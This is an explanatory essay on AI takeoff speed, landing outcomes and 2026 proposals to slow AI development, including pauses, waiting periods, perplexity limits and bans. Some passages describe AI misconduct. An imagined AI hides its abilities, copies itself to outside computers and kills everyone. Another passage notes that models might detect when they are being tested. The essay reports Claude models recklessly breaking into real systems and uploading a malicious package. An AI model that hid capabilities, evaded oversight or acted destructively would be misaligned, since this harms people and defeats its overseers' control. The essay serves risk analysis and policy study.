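Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, considers a soft takeoff under even more favourable conditions in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025). Arnold supposes that the first superintelligent AIs are somewhat kind, that experiments on weaker systems are informative, that defensive technology detects and stops any AI trying to improve itself out of control, and that the new AI economy sets the Earth aside as a protected zone. The scenario mainly lacks a full solution to the alignment problem, so nobody can safely use the most powerful AI to put permanent safeguards in place.

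Arnold guesses that most biological humans would still die or die out within 10 to 80 years, unless they gave up being human to keep up. He considers 80 years very unrealistic. Competition among AIs would cause this. Digital minds are easy to copy and alter, and at least one line of them is likely to be "grabby", meaning that it tries to spread and take as many resources as possible. Its copies inherit that tendency. Kindness to slower beings uses resources, so over many generations the kinder lines would shrink relative to the others.

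Grabby AIs could quickly become as numerous as the others, even if they start out rare. Suppose one AI in a million is grabby, but the grabby ones double in number every month while the others double every two months. The two groups would be equal in size after about 40 months.

For the first few years, there may be enough unused matter and energy in the solar system for everyone. Arnold borrows Hanson's term "dream time" for the present, in which wealth has grown faster than population and people can afford to be generous. He expects this period to end once the spare resources run out. Any permanent safeguard would therefore have to come early, while AIs that cared about people, or about anything else of value, were still strong enough to enforce it. A year's delay might be too long if AIs went through hundreds of years of change in that time.

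One reader replied that nobody who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have planned for electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet, and that any attempt then to design a permanently good future would have failed and might have made things much worse. The reader also feared that a power strong enough to police every AI would be an inescapable dictatorship, and preferred to muddle through. Arnold accepted that people might muddle their way to lasting safeguards, but still thought the safeguards were necessary.

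The outcome depends heavily on whether defence keeps working. Another reader pointed out that people who fell behind would survive, though they would lose the rest of the universe, if a group could make one region of space impossible to conquer. Arnold assumes that defenders hold out for a while and then lose to whoever first takes the resources of many stars. Nobody has evidence about this, and his range of dates is a guess.

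His argument also conflicts with the third premise. Dispersed power protects people from a single bad ruler, but it leaves nobody able to stop the competition he describes. A hard takeoff that left one well-meaning project in charge would avoid that competition, but people would have to trust the project completely.

### All four combinations

The next table gives an imaginary case for each combination of takeoff and landing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest the slow loss of control, Kokotajlo suggests the project that holds back, and Yudkowsky suggests the abrupt disaster.

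| | Soft landing | Hard landing |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft takeoff** | AI becomes far superhuman over twelve years. In the third year, AI agents shut down a payment network for two days, and governments start requiring outside tests. In the eighth, the tests catch a deceptive model while it is still too weak to escape, and its developer redesigns it. Voters secure a share of AI profits while employers still need them. | AI takes over most jobs within fifteen years, followed by most government posts. Wage taxes fall from half of state revenue to almost nothing. Elections continue, but no party dares to switch off the systems that feed the country, and officials no longer understand the laws those systems write. |
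| **Hard takeoff** | One laboratory's AI goes from human level to far superhuman in three weeks. It has the right aims from the start. The laboratory could take over the world but doesn't, and uses the AI to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. | An AI hides its abilities from its developers, copies itself onto outside computers and becomes superintelligent there within days. World output grows at its usual rate until the AI kills everyone. |

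Few people rely on a hard takeoff with a soft landing, because so much would have to go right the first time. The developers would have to give the AI the right aims before it became too powerful to correct, and they could not study a far superhuman AI beforehand. Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence if the AI could tell that it was being tested. The laboratory would also have to give up the chance to rule the world when nobody was strong enough to force it to.

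People also disagree about what would count as success. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI industry regard "handover", in which humanity survives but a benevolent AI decides its future, as one of the better outcomes. She quotes an essay by Scott Alexander, who says he would rather let a godlike AI choose the direction for itself and humanity if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented to the handover.

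A permanent handover of control to AI is a hard landing by the definition used here, however comfortable people are, because they no longer run their own affairs. One employee of a large AI company told Teslo that such a handover was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. He and Teslo could agree on every fact about such a future and still disagree about whether it had gone well. A reversible handover would be different, but it is hard to see how people could force a superintelligence to return control.

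### Why slower may still be safer

None of these arguments makes a hard takeoff look safer in general. The pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also follow a three-week takeoff, but would have much less time to build up. People can at least measure a slow loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that AI produces and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A government that saw either figure climb for five years could still act on it.

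Arnold warns against complacency in a soft takeoff. He wants safeguards in place before grabby AIs multiply, and a longer period before superintelligence would give people more time to prepare those safeguards. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly want people to build AI tools for negotiation and decision-making before they urgently need them.

Small steps help developers too. If a new model is only slightly more capable than one they have studied for a year, they have a better idea of where to look for problems. A dangerous ability could still appear between two versions, but developers are more likely to miss it when the gap is large.

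One of Arnold's readers is more pessimistic but still wants to go slowly. The reader doubts that it matters much whether the takeoff lasts five months, five years or twenty, because in each case people end up with no say in their future, much as *Homo erectus* lost out to smarter relatives. But the reader also compares superintelligence to a diagnosis of advanced cancer, where every year of delay is another good year of life even if the outcome is the same.

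### What happened in 2026

In 2026, AI research at Anthropic sped up to about twice its earlier pace, by METR's estimate, while the wider economy changed little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate how much the data centre boom had affected the US economy. By the third quarter, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that three quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which don't add to American output, and estimated that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise in the stock market brought the estimate to about 0.6%.

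Those figures leave out any gain from using AI. Furman thinks he sees a small gain, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to March 2026, while a broader measure of productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used their existing staff and machines, grew by just 0.07%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found only small effects on productivity, and noted that most firms used AI very little or not at all.

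The evidence on young workers is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of Americans. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the difference came from firms hiring fewer young people, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where AI mainly does the work instead of helping someone do it.

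The full study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025, revised 2026), treats these results as early signs, not proof that AI caused the gap. The pattern is weaker after allowing for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no noticeable fall in total employment.

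*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even when counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is compatible with the 19% gap, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a teacher is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

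So far, AI ability has risen quickly without much visible disruption. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until a sudden end, while Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. Modest effects in 2026 fit both views, because neither requires large ones yet. But they matter for the fourth premise. Employers still need people, so people still have the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose, although most have had little economic reason to use it.

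The clearest warnings came from the AI companies' own tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real.

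These failures were easy enough to see, as the second premise predicts. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and it published them. But this warning didn't protect other companies. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models on 20 September, about seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, because one of its research models had gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

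The incidents therefore led to better containment, which is the easier part of the problem. An engineer can disconnect a test machine in an afternoon, but it is much harder to train a model to stop when it has reason to think it is doing real damage. The cases are also weak evidence of what a model would do if it were trying to hide. Development also remained fast. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled is for October, after all four disclosures.

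### How much speed matters

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how speed and outcome could be connected. Suppose a takeoff consists of ten major improvements in AI, and each has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if developers hurry and a 2% chance if they are careful. Suppose also that each year in which powerful AIs compete without lasting safeguards carries a 1% chance of permanent loss of control. The table follows each case for twenty years.

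| | Risk from the ten improvements | Risk from years without safeguards | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year takeoff, hurried, no safeguards afterwards | 40% | 18% | 51% |
| One-year takeoff, hurried, lasting safeguards after one year | 40% | 1% | 41% |
| Twenty-year takeoff, equally hurried, no safeguards | 40% | 18% | 51% |
| Twenty-year takeoff, careful, no safeguards | 18% | 18% | 33% |
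| Twenty-year takeoff, careful, lasting safeguards after five years | 18% | 5% | 22% |

A twenty-year takeoff is as dangerous as a one-year takeoff if developers hurry in both. The longer takeoff is safer only if they use the extra time to be careful. A fast takeoff that ends in lasting safeguards turns out better than a slow one in which everybody hurries, though it seems unlikely that anyone would build good safeguards during a rushed year.

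A very hard takeoff rules out most precautions that people haven't already taken, because nobody can spend six months testing a model that will be obsolete in a week. A soft takeoff leaves time for precautions but doesn't ensure that people take them. Companies that fear losing to a rival may hurry through a ten-year takeoff as much as they would through a short one.

Takeoff speed is therefore a better guide to the outcome for hard takeoffs than for soft ones. We would have good reason to expect a hard landing from a three-day takeoff, but could infer much less about the outcome of a ten-year one. We would also need to know whether developers can tell a well-behaved AI from one that is pretending, whether any project is far enough ahead to ignore the rest, and whether governments and employers still need ordinary people when the important decisions are made.

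## Slowing AI development on purpose

In his 2005 talk, Vinge treated a soft takeoff as something to aim for as well as predict. He preferred enhancing human intelligence to banning research, and he saw practical advantages in enhancement. Thousands of researchers were already working on tools that help people think, many of them without any interest in the singularity. The internet could also let very large numbers of people follow events and offer advice.

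METR estimates that the recent acceleration at Anthropic came mostly from people working with AI, a form of the enhancement Vinge wanted. But those people were developing AI, so they also sped up the technology that everyone has to keep up with, while parliaments and regulators have had no comparable boost.

The main proposals of 2026 would slow AI development itself. To do that, people would need what the Federal Reserve has for the economy: a way to measure the pace, a way to change it, and enough time for the change to take effect.

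### Three proposals

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises how they would check on each other. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities.

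AI companies would also publish their research. Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios' *First look* that companies should share "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Dozens of companies would then catch up with the leaders, and nobody could build the kind of secret lead that Kokotajlo worried about in 2019. The countries would also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing capacity.

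Plan A is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and its dates already look late. The same group now expects that, unless somebody slows development, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, two years before the deal in the group's scenario. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international deal.

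Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

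He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait.

A waiting period directly slows the feedback loop. Developers could still do research with their older models, but only as fast as those models allowed. In the earlier hard-takeoff example, the pace began at four times the old rate and doubled with every two years' worth of progress, so ten years' worth took just under 12 months. If each increase in pace were delayed by 75 days, the same progress would take almost 16 months. With a 14-day delay, it would take about 12.5 months.

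Lifland gets similar delays from a more detailed model. A wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,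 which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The rest of the company's research continues in the meantime. A company can therefore give up much of its lead without slowing the takeoff much.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

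Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased "and as human capabilities grow". This leaves room for Vinge's idea, since more capable people could keep control of more capable machines. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the statement as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He may be right if the companies decide for themselves when a limit may rise, but he is too harsh if somebody independent decides.

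### Perplexity as a gauge

To set such limits, developers need a shared measure of how capable AI is. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, by giving each possible token a probability. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely options. If that probability rises to one half, its perplexity falls to 2, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

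Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called *pretraining loss*. OpenAI measures it on some of its own source code that the models did not see in training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. If the logarithm is natural, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this gauge has remained useful while many other tests have become obsolete. The gauge also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to a measure of computing power for this reason.

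*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes figures OpenAI published for 13 models. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If developers agreed to stop at a loss 0.05 below the current level, they would have less than four months to prepare safeguards before reaching it at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

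That is very little time for a government. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The next table compares four OpenAI models, using scores Kaplan cites from Anthropic's overall measure of capability.

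| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat by changing the training in ways that worsen the measured loss but leave the model just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

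The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Comparing companies would also take work. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so people can compare the shapes of the two published curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

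Kaplan's first objection is the most serious. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of its size, based on reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier for such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress, which would roughly cancel the recent doubling at Anthropic. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to them, especially if they respond to the limit by putting all their effort into later stages of training.

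The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki himself listed as one weakness of his proposal that it neglects later training, and he wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add measures of what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The speedup is closest to what people need to know about a takeoff, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that it is also one of the hardest to measure.

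### How a pause can make a takeoff harder

Even with a good gauge, developers could make a takeoff more abrupt by pausing in the wrong way. Suppose a takeoff requires seven units of research. A laboratory has enough chips to do one unit in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, so the takeoff lasts three years.

Now suppose the laboratory pauses for three years before it starts but keeps buying chips at the same rate. When it starts, it can do eight units a year, so the whole takeoff takes ten and a half months. The pause has turned a soft takeoff into something close to a hard one, and has postponed its end by only ten and a half months.

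Gan, an economist, builds a fuller model of this effect. In it, computing power doubles every six months, but research needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. More capable AI also speeds up research. Without a pause, the model's takeoff lasts 18 months, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

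| Length of pause | Computing power at the restart | Length of takeoff after the restart | Time from start of pause to end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 18 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 23.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 30.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 3.6 months | 39.6 months |

A pause could lead to a better outcome even if the takeoff that follows is faster. In Gan's model, safety research continues during the pause, and its findings make every later system less dangerous. The model puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% if two rival countries race, 27% if both pause for a year, and 7% if both pause for two. It assumes an illustrative starting level of risk, so only the comparison between these figures is informative.

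Even the comparison depends on what happens after the first country finishes its takeoff. Gan's main version assumes that the other country's AI is then no longer a danger, perhaps because the winner can defend against it. If the other country instead completes its own, less careful takeoff, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%, almost as high as in a race.

People could prevent the sudden acceleration by limiting chips as well as research. In the simple example, if the laboratory's computing power stayed the same during the pause and then grew as before, the takeoff would again last three years. They could also lift the limit on research gradually, allowing the laboratory one unit of research in the first year after the pause, two in the second and four in the third. The laboratory could use its leftover chips to serve customers or study safety.

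Limiting chips would not stop researchers from having ideas. Larsen and colleagues warn of an *overhang*, progress that companies have already made but can't yet use. Under a limit on perplexity, a company could keep discovering better training methods and apply them all at once when the limit ended. Someone could also steal the methods before then. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in algorithms too.

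Other ways of slowing down also create overhangs. A company that moves chips from research to serving customers can move them back. A waiting period leaves a better model ready for use, though only 60 to 90 days' worth of improvement builds up at a time. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst does more harm than the extra time did good.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

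Many people object that a company or country that slows down will fall behind. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. One reason Amodei gives for not stopping is the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while continuing to restrict chip exports. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many more years than the American lead allows, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough.

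In Gan's model, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops completely. Catching up takes longer than six months because the rival gets 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader, and has less to copy as it draws level.

But in the model, a waiting period can raise the world's risk if only one country adopts it. Gan tests a rule, of the kind Amodei proposes, that makes one country do its research with AI models from some months earlier. This lowers the risk from that country's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the world's risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most when AI is most capable and so lets a less careful rival catch up at the most dangerous time. If the country instead devotes 5% of its computing power to capabilities research and 25% to safety throughout the takeoff, the world's risk falls to 41%.

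Better security helps in either case. Halving the rival's copying rate delays its catching up by about three months. This supports Amodei's decision to delay training while Anthropic protected its weights.

If both countries pause, each needs enough time to respond if the other cheats. The time available shrinks as chips accumulate. At the start of Gan's pause, the rival would need 12 months of secret research to catch up. It would need 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the gap between the two countries' AI had not changed.

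Gan uses a simple game to find out how long an agreement could last. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of inspections, racing is worth 1, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts development and both race. A country with a 32% chance of getting caught can expect about 2.5 from cheating, so it gains nothing by breaking the agreement.

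As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep that 32% chance. With Gan's invented costs, inspections cost more after 18.9 months than the 1.5 that each country gains by not racing. The agreement can last 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but it can't begin if they cost twice as much. A verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because keeping it becomes more valuable.

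These results seriously challenge Plan A, in which the pause lasts five years and followers deliberately catch up with the leaders. In Gan's model, a rival with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Plan A partly addresses this problem. Public research should make secret projects easier to spot, and a country that can destroy a cheating rival's chips doesn't have to race it. Gan's model omits that second response. But the threat to destroy chips works only if the other country believes it, and carrying it out could start a war.

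### Regulatory capture and outright bans

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 article *AI leaders beg*. The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, often by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to comply. Amodei points to exemptions for smaller companies, such as those in the California and New York laws for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. But Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether these exemptions spare them the cost of complying.

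The timing has also made people suspicious. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic issued an earlier call for a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Sceptics in the article saw such warnings as a business strategy that would bring more regulation to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing towards it.

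Parts of Amodei's plan fit the charge poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would ask for the opposite on both points. A wait before using the most capable models would also hurt the leading companies most. The critics still have good reason to want outsiders to measure progress, since a company could benefit from judging its own progress too favorably.

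Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. The magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalise AI systems that already exist.

The best argument for a ban is that people who wait can change their minds later, but may not be able to undo a decision to build. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that if people wait until superintelligence is provably safe, almost everyone will still get the benefits. Its proposed ban would cover only systems that combine autonomy, generality and very high capability. A program like AlphaGo, which is superhuman at a single game, would remain legal.

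Delaying AI would harm people who die before its benefits arrive. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *Engineering the future* accepts that slower medical progress is a real harm, but argues that scientists with good AI tools could make most of that progress anyway, and that cures would be little use if AI caused a war or the collapse of society.

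Vinge's doubts about bans may also apply less to frontier AI than to other research. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which inspectors can find and count. But if better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips, a ban becomes harder to enforce each year. A permanent ban would therefore need the same limits on chips and algorithms as a temporary pause.

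In November Casar proposed a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. AI companies have used AI for years to filter training data and make chips run more efficiently, and at the other extreme an AI might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Under a ban, lawmakers would have to decide which of these uses to forbid while AI takes over more of the research every few months. Amodei's waiting period avoids that decision because it restricts when developers may use a new model for research.
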